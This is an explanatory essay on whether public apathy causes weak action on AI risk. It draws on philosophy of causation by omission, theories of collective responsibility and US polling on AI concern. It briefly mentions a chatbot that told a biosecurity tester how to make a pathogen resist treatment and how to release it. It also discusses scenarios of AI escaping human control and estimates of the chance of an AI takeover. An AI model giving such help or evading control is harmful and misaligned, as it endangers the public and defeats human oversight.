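# Public apathy about AI risk as a cause of poor outcomes, and the evidence on collective action in technology governance

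## What the claim about apathy says

Public apathy is one explanation that campaigners, researchers and commentators give for weak action on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The usual argument is that the public does not care enough about AI risk, so governments and companies do too little, and things go worse than they had to. People said much the same about other dangers before AI became a public issue. According to *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, a 2022 Australian Book Review review of a book about threats to human survival, most people and most politicians spend little time on whether humans will still exist in a hundred years, and "complacency generally prevails" even about very large man-made risks.

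The best-known person to make the argument about AI is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024 for work on neural networks. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* summarises a 2025 television interview in which Hinton put the chance that AI eventually takes control at 10 to 20 per cent and complained that "people haven't got it yet". Hinton said the big companies were lobbying for even less regulation than the little that existed. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that Hinton's remedy was to "have the public put pressure on governments".

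In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman expects the political response to AI to fail as it did on climate change, only faster. Al Gore's climate film briefly had the world's attention in 2006, but Bregman calls the political response that followed "so weak and so half-hearted" that people now live with the consequences. For AI, he blames a narrower group than the public as a whole: journalists, academics and the political left, because they keep dismissing the technology as hype.

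Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the claim most fully in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, and they want the public to press for AI regulation. They argue that policymakers in democracies respond to public demand, and respond more when an issue has high salience, meaning that people rank it high among the problems they think important. Most people favour strong rules for AI but rank AI low. When the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions decide it. In the United States in 2025, these were a powerful technology lobby and an administration sympathetic to it, so policy by default speeds AI up.

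These are different complaints. Hinton says the public has not understood the danger, Bregman says intellectuals refuse to believe in it, and Trippenbach and colleagues found in surveys that people want regulation but give other issues higher priority.

### Which risks

"AI risk" is a loose name for several kinds of harm, including job loss and misuse. As an example of misuse, Bregman describes David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert hired by an AI company to test a chatbot, which told him how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a transit system. Accidents are unintended harms from systems that their owners could still switch off. The suicide of a teenager after conversations with a chatbot, which the press covered widely in August 2025, is arguably an example. Hinton worries most about loss of human control, in which AI systems become more capable than people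 and pursue their own goals, and nobody can stop them. Bregman adds concentrated power, since the owners of machines that do most of the work would no longer need other people's labour, taxes or votes.

The claim that the public is apathetic about AI risk has to name a risk before anyone can test it, because a person can be indifferent to one risk and furious about another. The public might well be apathetic about extinction but care a lot about electricity prices. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) claims in its subtitle that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while "most people have bigger problems". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks that people's attention to present economic troubles "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the computer network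 that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Until September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, much of the American backlash against AI concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

### From belief to outcome

Several things lie between an indifferent public and a bad result: belief that the risk is real, the priority people give it, participation, organised pressure, a decision by a government or company, and the outcome itself. For apathy to do the damage, something near the start of this chain has to be in short supply, and a larger supply of it has to make a difference at every later step. (Whether a failure to act can be a cause at all is a further question, which theories of causation answer in different ways.)

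If the public is apathetic about AI risk, either people doubt the danger or have never heard of it, or they believe in it but don't make it a priority. The second explanation looks more likely for the United States, at least for catastrophic risk. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two top issues.

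People who consider AI risk a priority then have to act on it by voting, writing letters, donating or volunteering. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how easily this fails to happen. Someone reads that a senior safety researcher puts the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, mentions it to whoever is there, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. The person could do all this while believing the warning.

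Scattered acts also have to add up to pressure that a minister or chief executive would notice. That takes organisations, and people who would benefit from an organisation's work can leave others to do it. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, puts the whole field of AI safety governance at roughly 45 organisations and 500 people, compared with 3,907 non-governmental organisations with observer status at the United Nations climate body. These are mostly groups of professional staff rather than mass movements, so the comparison is better evidence of lobbying capacity than of how many citizens are willing to act.

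Decision-makers then have to respond, and popular support alone does not guarantee that they will. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, lists policies that the US Congress has left unchanged for years. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and a plurality has wanted to end the Cuban embargo since 1999, yet the federal ban and the embargo both remain. Kuperman argues that Congress acts reliably only when an issue threatens its members' re-election. The third example, the slow American ban on asbestos, is weaker evidence because, as Kuperman concedes, there is little polling on it. Even the marijuana and embargo examples have more than one possible explanation. Voters may have agreed with the change without caring much about it, or they may have cared but failed to move Congress.

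Governments can also change course for reasons that have little to do with the public. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, points to the British "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023. Its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called an "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, announced there that he had not come to talk about safety. Whittlestone's possible explanations include changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the share of people in various polls who said they were concerned about losing control of AI held fairly steady at about 60 per cent over roughly the same years. If so, something other than public concern moved the governments. Carpenter (2026), in *‘In the interest of abundant neglect’*, suspects it was money. AI companies and groups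 with ties to them have spent heavily on American elections, and some of the politicians who might have taken up the issue have received millions of dollars in support from them.

*The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay from CeSIA, places the missing belief among the 100 to 1,000 people whose views will decide policy, rather than among the public. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). Similarly, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI and extinction, says its authors often meet policymakers in Washington who assume that the companies have their systems under control. The CeSIA essay's author briefs officials for a living, which the essay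 declares as a conflict of interest. But if the essay is right, a campaign could influence the decision without first persuading the public.

In an optimistic version of the same chain, humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it grows. The Yudkowsky and Soares site attributes this view to the chief executive of Google, along with the view that the risk is fairly high. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reckless. Events in September 2026 gave the optimistic version a little support. One Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning drew 142 million views on X, and Axios reported that within about two days, senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were talking about the dangers. This shows that attention can shift quickly, though talk from senators is still some way short of a law.

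The last step in the claim is that the government's decision reduces harm. The CeSIA essay cites a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the chance of an AI takeover would fall from about 45 per cent with roughly today's level of effort to about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement. Greenblatt has since revised his estimate to a smaller fall. These are one person's judgements, and nobody has measured such an effect, but they illustrate the large gap the claim requires between what governments do and what they could do.

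Other people think a poor outcome could come from too much restriction. Dean Ball, a policy writer whose position the same essay summarises, takes the prospect of superhuman AI fairly seriously but still prefers light regulation. Ball thinks that early rules may lock in the wrong framework and that the US government is too incompetent and self-serving to write good ones. Bregman, who wants far more public alarm, opposes a moratorium, arguing that data centres refused by California will be built in Texas, and those refused by Texas will be built in Abu Dhabi. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton calls AI "mostly very good", mainly because of its potential in healthcare and education, and sees no chance of stopping its development. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an older essay, predicted that substantial regulation would arrive by default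 and urged readers to worry about whether it would be well aimed.

A poor outcome is best understood as one where governments or companies could have acted differently at the time and left people clearly better off. Examples include a catastrophe that a safety rule would have prevented, and a medical treatment that arrives ten years late because of a rule that prevented no harm. By this definition, an engaged public could also cause a poor outcome if it demanded the wrong thing and got it.

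The whole argument can also be unlikely to hold even if each of the five steps from belief to outcome is plausible. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 33 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because the steps are not really independent and politicians sometimes act on what they expect voters to want before anyone has organised.

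### Four people who do nothing

Strictly, apathy means not caring about an issue. In everyday use, it also describes people who have not heard of the problem, people who care more about other things, and people who care a great deal but see no point in acting. A person in any of these four groups might never have signed a petition or written to a politician about AI.

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks most of the public and most policymakers have never heard that some of the people who build AI systems are afraid of losing control of them, and that organisations which agonise over how to persuade people have mistaken the problem. For example, an office manager who uses a chatbot to tidy up her emails may never have heard of these fears, and telling her might be enough to make her care. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from If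 Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that a society cannot stop a race it does not know is happening.

Tom has heard all about the risk and does not mind it. He is the only one of the four who is apathetic in the strict sense, and explaining the risk better will not make him care. He may respond to a harm that affects something he does care about, such as his trade or his children. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of appeal, hoping that pressure over everyday harms will also produce rules against the catastrophic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will, having watched colleagues in Washington work for years on lesser dangers and achieve little.

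Rosa thinks AI could well end badly. Her rent has gone up, her mother is waiting for an operation, and she votes on housing and health. The Argument's poll asked voters for their top two issues. Someone can leave AI off that list and still care about it quite a lot, so the poll doesn't show that voters like Rosa "don't care", as its headline put it. She does not need another warning, but a candidate who connects AI to her rent or her mother's hospital might change her vote, and so might an event that pushes AI up her list.

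Daniel puts AI first but does nothing, because he is sure the companies will build it whatever anyone does. He may have picked up this fatalism from the industry. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable. One reader who agreed with Bregman's essay commented that they felt like a deer in headlights, "aware of what's coming, unable to move". More alarm could deepen Daniel's fatalism. He needs evidence that action has worked before and something specific to do with other people.

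A campaign that treats all four people as if they were Ines will reach only Ines. Surveys can also fail to distinguish them. A question about whether people worry groups Rosa with Daniel, while a question about top issues separates Daniel from the other three but doesn't distinguish those three from each other. Descriptions of behaviour are just as ambiguous. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) says that "we moved on" and began using AI to plan children's birthday parties, which could describe Tom, Rosa or Daniel.

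Someone who has weighed the warnings and found them unconvincing disagrees with them, which is different from any of these positions. Calling her apathetic assumes that she is wrong. Most of the people Bregman attacks have written articles on the subject and disagree in this way.

There are also two rival accounts of why people stay passive. One is that people stay out of politics because unresponsive institutions give them no way in. Transformer extends this charge to AI safety work, which it says has "excluded the public by design". The other is that passivity is a sensible response to an uncertain risk, especially for someone who, as *AI risk and the rational voter* argues, could do almost nothing to change the result even with perfectly accurate beliefs about it.

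## When a failure to act counts as a cause

If apathy does harm, it does so through what people don't do, such as write to a legislator, join a group or vote on the issue. Philosophers call a failure to act an omission, and they disagree about whether omissions can cause anything.

Suppose Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dries up and dies. Most people would say that Barry's failure caused its death. But Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either, and if he had, it would have lived. The same is true of everyone else who could have watered it. In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, McGrath (2002) uses this case to pose a dilemma. Either omissions never cause anything, so Barry did not cause the plant's death, or they cause far more than most people think, and Carlos caused it too.

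Some philosophers think a cause has to pass something physical, such as energy, to its effect, so failing to water a plant can't cause its death. Others, following David Lewis, think counterfactual dependence is enough, meaning that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The plant's death depends in this way on Barry's failure to water it, but also on Carlos's. If the physical view is right, public indifference has never caused a weak law, whereas on Lewis's view it may have caused many. But then so may the indifference of foreigners who could have paid for a campaign and never thought of it.

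Lewis argues that Carlos's omission is a cause, but one that people wouldn't normally bother to mention. McGrath replies that people would deny it is a cause. If someone asked Alice whether Carlos had caused her plant's death, she would say no and believe it. The philosopher Helen Beebee suggests instead that omissions help to explain events without causing them, and that people confuse explaining with causing. McGrath objects that Carlos's omission explains the death in the same way that Barry's does, so people who confused explaining with causing would call both omissions causes.

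McGrath's own solution is that a norm separates Barry from Carlos. She rejects the simpler idea that Barry's omission counts as a cause because he was the person most likely to have saved the plant. In her counterexample, Larry is a habitual liar who promises to water a plant because he wants to see it die. A passing neighbour was more likely than Larry to save the plant, but Larry's omission still caused its death. She also rejects the idea that an omission counts only when someone had a moral duty to act, because an alarm clock has no duties but can make its owner late by not ringing.

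She settles on a broader idea of what is supposed to happen. In her account, an omission causes an event if the missing act would have prevented the event and would have been a normal way of preventing it. She adds a clause for longer chains, such as the death of a bug that fed on the plant. The act needs to be normal by only one standard, which could come from a promise, the usual care of houseplants, the function of a clock or habit. If Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and one week forgets, his omission is a cause of its death, although he had no obligation to water it. Breaking a promise is normal by the standard of Larry's own record but not by the standard of promising, so his omission also counts as a cause.

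### Testing the idea on people

In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) tested whether ordinary people judge omissions in this way. In their first experiment, 58 Americans read about an invented ball game in which Zach doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where an opponent is standing, and the opponent knocks Harmon out of the game. There were two versions of the story. Harmon's fate depended equally on Zach's silence in both, but the rules allowed Zach to speak in one and forbade it in the other. Of the 29 people who read that he was allowed to speak, 21 (72 per cent) agreed that his silence caused Harmon to go out, compared with 7 of the 29 (24 per cent) who read that he was forbidden to.

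The second experiment, with 65 people, is closer to the case of a public and a government that both fail to act. A machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate oiled it. When oiling was Janet's job and nobody expected Kate to do it, 96 per cent of participants said that Janet's omission caused the breakdown and 21 per cent said that Kate's did. When Kate was the official backup, the figures were 95 per cent for Janet and 92 per cent for Kate. People are therefore willing to name two omissions as causes of the same event. By analogy, they could call both public apathy and government inaction causes of weak AI policy if they see the public as a backup.

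These studies used small online samples and stories with very clear rules. They show how people use the word "cause", which may differ from what causation is. Henne and colleagues also describe a rival explanation of an earlier experiment of this kind, which is that participants called a professor a cause because they wanted to blame him. If that is right, a campaigner who is angry with the public will be quick to call its apathy a cause.

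*Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen 2022) also challenges the theory itself, with counterexamples based on revolvers. In a single-action revolver, the shooter pulls the hammer back by hand, and a catch called the sear holds it there. Pulling the trigger moves the sear away, so the hammer falls and the gun fires. The gun fires partly because the sear is not blocking the hammer, which is normal, since the gun is designed to work that way. Philosophers call this double prevention, because pulling the trigger causes the shot by preventing the sear from preventing it.

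The revolver example counts against Henne and colleagues' claim that absences are causes only when they are abnormal. McGrath's definition can account for the example, because a sear that holds the hammer back is a normal way for a gun not to fire. But in a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, so the sear could prevent the shot only if the gun malfunctioned. The sear is therefore not a normal preventer, yet its absence still seems to help cause the shot. Vaassen allows that a refined theory might account for this case, or that people might turn out not to call such absences causes.

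Public silence could sometimes work like the sear. Suppose an agency's draft rule takes effect unless enough people object within sixty days. Nobody expects the public to object to most drafts, so the silence is normal, but it is still a step in how the rule takes effect. But the usual complaint about AI is that people should have demanded something and didn't, which makes them more like Barry than like the sear.

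### Were citizens supposed to act?

On the norm-based view, someone who calls apathy a cause of weak AI policy assumes that citizens were supposed to act. If citizens weren't supposed to act, they are in the same position as Carlos.

McGrath's definition requires only one standard that public apathy violates, and one is easy to find. People might have a moral duty to help prevent serious harm, democracy might need citizens who keep an eye on their government, or a public that usually protests about dangerous technologies might have failed to protest about this one. The claim that apathy is a cause is therefore easy to defend but not very informative, since there will nearly always be some standard by which people should have done more.

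In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a patient who stays ill because none of 100 doctors treats him, although only one was assigned to him. Halpern ranks the possible situations by how normal they are, and on a sensible ranking only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. But Halpern raises the worry that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom, because they can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking.

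In AI policy, legislators and regulators look like the assigned doctor. Citizens look more like Kate in the experiment with the machine, a backup who should step in when the people with the job don't do it. There are at least three reasons to doubt that citizens should have stepped in here.

One excuse for not acting is limited time. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that people have to weigh their reasons for joining one collective effort against their reasons for joining others and against their own convenience. Rosa, who votes on housing and health, might spend two evenings a week on a tenants' campaign. If citizens only have a duty to do something about some serious public problem, she has done it, and her silence about AI doesn't violate that duty. Anyone who says she should have worked on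 AI would have to show that it was a better use of her evenings. But lack of time is a much better excuse for not organising a campaign than for not writing a letter, which takes perhaps twenty minutes.

Another excuse for inaction is that experts disagree. Hinton takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, other well-informed people think it is hype, and most citizens have no good way to tell who is right. But this only partly excuses inaction. If half the engineers who looked at a bridge thought it might collapse, the people who drive over it would have good reason to ask for an inspection, though perhaps not to demand its demolition. Likewise, disagreement about AI weakens the case for demanding drastic measures more than it weakens the case for asking the government to investigate.

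The most serious doubt is about which policy would help. Even people who take advanced AI seriously disagree about this. Ball distrusts early rules, and Bregman opposes a moratorium. Someone who can't tell whether a proposed rule would do more good than harm has a reason to stay silent that doesn't depend on feeling powerless and would be just as strong if they had the deciding vote. That reason is weaker for measures that seem useful whoever turns out to be right, such as making companies report accidents.

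It is therefore fairly plausible that citizens who had heard the warnings and had some time to spare should have taken small, cautious steps, but much less plausible that the whole public should have campaigned for a particular law.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Even when everyone agrees about the norms, a separate problem arises when many people contribute to an outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote would not have changed the result, so none of the votes caused the victory under the simple counterfactual test.

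Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* deals with this by allowing some other facts to change first. Roughly, a vote is a cause of the victory if the result would depend on it after some change to the other votes. The paper then defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that factor decisive. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before a given voter became decisive. So k is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. When the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In a 1001–0 election, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

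These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, because the six winners of the 6–5 vote have a degree of 1 each, which adds up to 6. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. To adapt one of their examples, suppose two people leave rubbish on a porch, one of them nine times as much as the other, and the porch collapses, as it would have under either load alone. Each person has a degree of 1/2, although the one with the bigger load seems more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, which would give the two people 0.9 and 0.1. Similar weights could make a company with a large lobbying budget count for more than an individual letter-writer.

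The measure also leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter morally. American tort law often ignores the measure, since a wrongdoer's liability does not shrink just because somebody else also caused the injury. Still, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, the way people assign responsibility.

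A second measure, the degree of blame, takes into account what a person knew before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility the person might turn out to have, weighted by how likely the person thought each possibility was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman who had the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because before firing, each thought there was a one in ten chance that his rifle had the live bullets.

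Chockler and Halpern also describe a patient who dies after a doctor gives them a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and the degree is high when judged by what a competent doctor would have believed. The office manager who has never heard that some AI developers fear losing control of their systems is in a similar position. She is not to blame for her silence unless she should have found out, and it is hard to see why she should have if the warnings never reached the news she follows.

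### An invented example: the rule that needed 100,000 letters

Suppose a legislature will pass an AI safety rule if 100,000 people write in support of it. Only 60,000 do, and the rule fails.

Daniel, who worries about AI but thinks action is pointless, did not write. For his letter to be decisive, 39,999 other silent people would have had to write, so his degree of responsibility is 1/40,000. That fraction is the same whether the country has 50,000 silent people or 50 million, because it depends only on how many more letters were needed. But if the public's silence is treated as a single factor, its degree of responsibility is 1, because the rule would have passed with enough letters and no other change.

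A campaigner who says that apathy defeated the rule and a citizen who says "my letter would have changed nothing" can therefore both be right. The silence should be treated as one factor only if something could have moved the 40,000 people together. That might be an organiser, a frightening accident or a chain reaction like the one in Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins once enough others have. If nothing could have done so, the silence was the result of 40,000 separate decisions and can't be counted as a single cause.

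Now suppose that a committee would have blocked the rule anyway. The failure is then overdetermined, meaning that several factors were each enough to produce it. On the simple counterfactual test, the public's silence did not cause the failure, because the rule would have failed even with 100,000 letters. The committee did not cause it either, because with only 60,000 letters the rule would have failed under a friendly committee too. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this odd result. One change, a friendlier committee, would make the silence decisive, so the silence's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

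| Who or what is silent | Friendly committee | Committee that would block the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One silent person | 1/40,000 | 1/40,001 |
| The public's silence as one factor | 1 | 1/2 |

The figure of 1/2 depends on how one describes the case. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows the odd possibility that Billy throws accurately and still misses, and 1/2 if it doesn't. Similarly, the committee in the example never got the chance to block the rule. If one holds that fact fixed and imagines that the missing letters were sent, the silence becomes decisive again and its degree of responsibility returns to 1. That seems wrong when the committee was certain to block the rule, because it means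 imagining a hostile committee that for some reason does nothing.

Judging how much apathy mattered therefore requires knowing what would have happened at the next stage. The public's silence and the committee's hostility may also be connected. The committee might be hostile because companies lobbied it, and people might have stayed silent because they expected it to ignore them. In that case, more people would have written to a friendlier committee.

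Daniel's blame is even smaller than his responsibility. Suppose that before the deadline he thought the campaign was equally likely to fall 40,000 letters short or to succeed without him, and he expected no trouble from the committee. His degree of blame for the failure is then half of 1/40,000, or 1/80,000.

### Why write if one letter changes nothing?

With numbers like these, Daniel could reasonably ask why he should write at all. The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls this the problem of collective impact. It arises when enough people acting in a certain way could prevent serious harm, but no single act seems to make a difference. She writes mostly about consumer choices and climate change, but she points out in a footnote to *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that petitions and protests can raise the same problem.

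Her main example, Drops of Water, comes from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are intensely thirsty. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be taken to the men and shared equally. If most people pour in their pints, the men's suffering will end. But one pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, to each man's share, and no man can feel the difference. Each person with a pint can therefore argue that giving it away would be pointless, and if they all reason like that, the men stay thirsty.

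A popular answer is that a small chance of making a large difference can be worth taking, but doubt about whether the difference would be good can remove the reason to act, even when the chance of being decisive stays the same. In the invented example, suppose Daniel has a one in a million chance of writing the letter that brings the total to exactly 100,000, and that the rule would prevent $200 million of harm. The expected benefit of his letter is $200, which is enough to justify spending twenty minutes on it. If he also thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the rule is a mistake and would do $200 million of harm instead, the expected benefit falls to $20. At 50 per cent, it falls to zero.

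Nefsky thinks the expected-value answer counts either too little or too much as wrong. In many cases the chance of making a difference may be so small that a minor inconvenience outweighs it, and then nobody has to do anything. If the chance is large enough to matter, the answer implies that people who seem to be doing nothing wrong are acting wrongly. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a gas-guzzling SUV along a scenic highway for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who hardly uses energy but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can produce the same emissions as one of Lavish's, so if the expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too. If expected value makes it wrong for Tom not to write one letter, it could also make it wrong for an exhausted campaigner who has written forty to skip the next. Nye and colleagues, who defend a version of the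 expected-value view, think there are good replies to both objections.

Nefsky herself thinks an act can help without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her own work, Nefsky (2016) describes a Clinton voter who would probably admit that her vote won't change the result but still thinks of it as progress towards a win. Nefsky thinks the voter is right about something important. Asker (2023) sets out the conditions in *The problem of collective impact*. An act can help if, at the time, the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act this way, and might happen partly because enough do.

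Asker illustrates this with a sinking ship whose passengers are bailing out water with buckets. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, the passengers may be part of what keeps it afloat, but their work is superfluous because the ship was safe anyway. Without the pumps, each bucket could help, even if no single bucket decides whether the ship sinks. Similarly, Daniel's letter could help if the number of letters might decide whether the rule passes. If the committee is certain to block the rule, his letter can't help it pass.

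Several philosophers doubt that Nefsky's account solves the problem. Asker argues that it fails the tests Nefsky applies to other answers, which require the reason to act to be weighty enough, cover all the relevant cases and favour the particular act that is needed. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that the account gives bad results in some cases, and that any reason people have to act when they seem unable to make a difference can't be the one Nefsky identifies. Nye and colleagues would keep the idea of helping but measure it by the chance of making a difference. Otherwise, they say, it can't explain why someone should help to organise a union rather than argue with hostile strangers on social media.

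So Daniel isn't fully excused from writing just because his letter won't decide the outcome. But the idea of helping doesn't establish how strong his reason to write is, which he needs to know if he has several causes to choose from.

Another answer is that people should take part because it makes them members of a group that does good. The philosophers Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren defend a simple version, in which anyone who adds water to the cart counts as a participant if enough others do too. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects with a story about two starving hikers and a vending machine. Granola bars cost four dollars and the machine gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another a ten-dollar bill and a third a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter wouldn't buy a fourth.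 The quarter's owner would count as a participant by putting it in, but seems to have no moral reason to do so.

Nefsky argues that even if participation mattered in itself, someone could participate by adding a single drop to the cart and keeping the rest of the pint. If everyone did that, the men would stay thirsty. The view also implies that people have just as much reason to add their pints when a machine is certain to fill the cart anyway, although they surely have more reason when the men's relief depends on their pints. Nefsky still thinks participation can add to a person's reasons once it is clear that the act could help.

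The same objections apply to some actions people take on AI. Adding a slogan to a social media profile might make someone part of a movement without bringing a law any closer. Campaigners who count such people as active may think they have solved their apathy problem even though this activity has no effect.

### Explaining, blaming and changing

Someone who says that apathy caused a poor outcome could be explaining the outcome, assigning blame for it, or identifying what people could change to get a better one. These are easy to confuse because people tend to look for causes when they want to do something about a problem. Henne and colleagues report that Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe give roughly this explanation for why norms influence causal judgements.

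The explanation of why the rule failed depends on how many letters arrived, how many would have been enough and what the committee would have done, not on whether citizens had a duty to write. In practice, the number needed is rarely known, so the evidence would have to come from comparing similar decisions in which the public was more or less active.

Blame requires the norm, and it also depends on what people knew and how hard it was for them to act. The committee members, whose job was to examine the rule, might deserve a lot of blame if they blocked it to please a donor. Daniel might deserve a little and the office manager none, although both are among the people whose silence explains the result.

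The best way to get a different outcome next time may be to approach someone who did nothing wrong. Larry is to blame for the dead plant, but if Alice wants her next plant to live, she should ask someone more reliable rather than try to reform him. A group that wants the AI rule to pass next year has to compare how hard it would be to get another 40,000 letters with how hard it would be to change a few committee votes. The office manager might be one of the easiest people to persuade, since nobody has ever asked her. But if letters can't sway the committee, another 40,000 won't get the rule passed, no matter how much the people who stayed silent were at fault.

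## How much people care about AI risk

Tom, Rosa, Daniel and the office manager are imaginary, so we need survey data to know how common people like each of them are. Pollsters have measured concern (whether people worry about AI or want the government to control it) and priority (where they rank AI among other issues). They have seldom measured action, such as writing to an official or changing a vote. In the United States, which supplies most of the recent data, concern about AI is high, but people give it low priority.

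### Concern

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Another 11 per cent were not concerned at all. The poll followed several public warnings about rogue AI agents and surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

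Reuters and Ipsos put similar questions to registered voters in a six-day poll that ended on 5 October. A Chinese-language summary, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), reports that 62 per cent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. It also reports that 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 per cent for competition from foreign workers, 73 per cent for big companies and 60 per cent for illegal immigrants.

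Many people also worry that AI will harm them personally. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, published in June, in which about half worried that someone in their household would lose a job to AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of workers worried about losing their jobs or hours because of AI.

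Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity, although the two groups were about equally concerned in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives was 45 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2026. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, covered in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

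Support for regulation is broader. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from interviews with 1,320 adults in June and July. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68 per cent said too little and 8 per cent said too much. Among Democrats, 80 per cent said too little, as did 58 per cent of Republicans.

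The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), states that 73 per cent supported robust regulation and 12 per cent opposed it. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

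If apathy means not caring, then, most Americans are not apathetic about AI.

### Priority

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. Another 4 per cent or so put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, presumably because of jobs or electricity bills. So about 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else, and that gap may only reflect rounding. Believing that AI is likely to wipe out humanity seems to have had very little to do with treating it as a political priority.

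The 27 per cent who called extinction "likely" may really believe it and still vote on rent, as Rosa does. Or many of them may have given the pollster an easy answer that they don't believe in any way that would affect what they do. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would mean the public is less concerned than the headline figures suggest.

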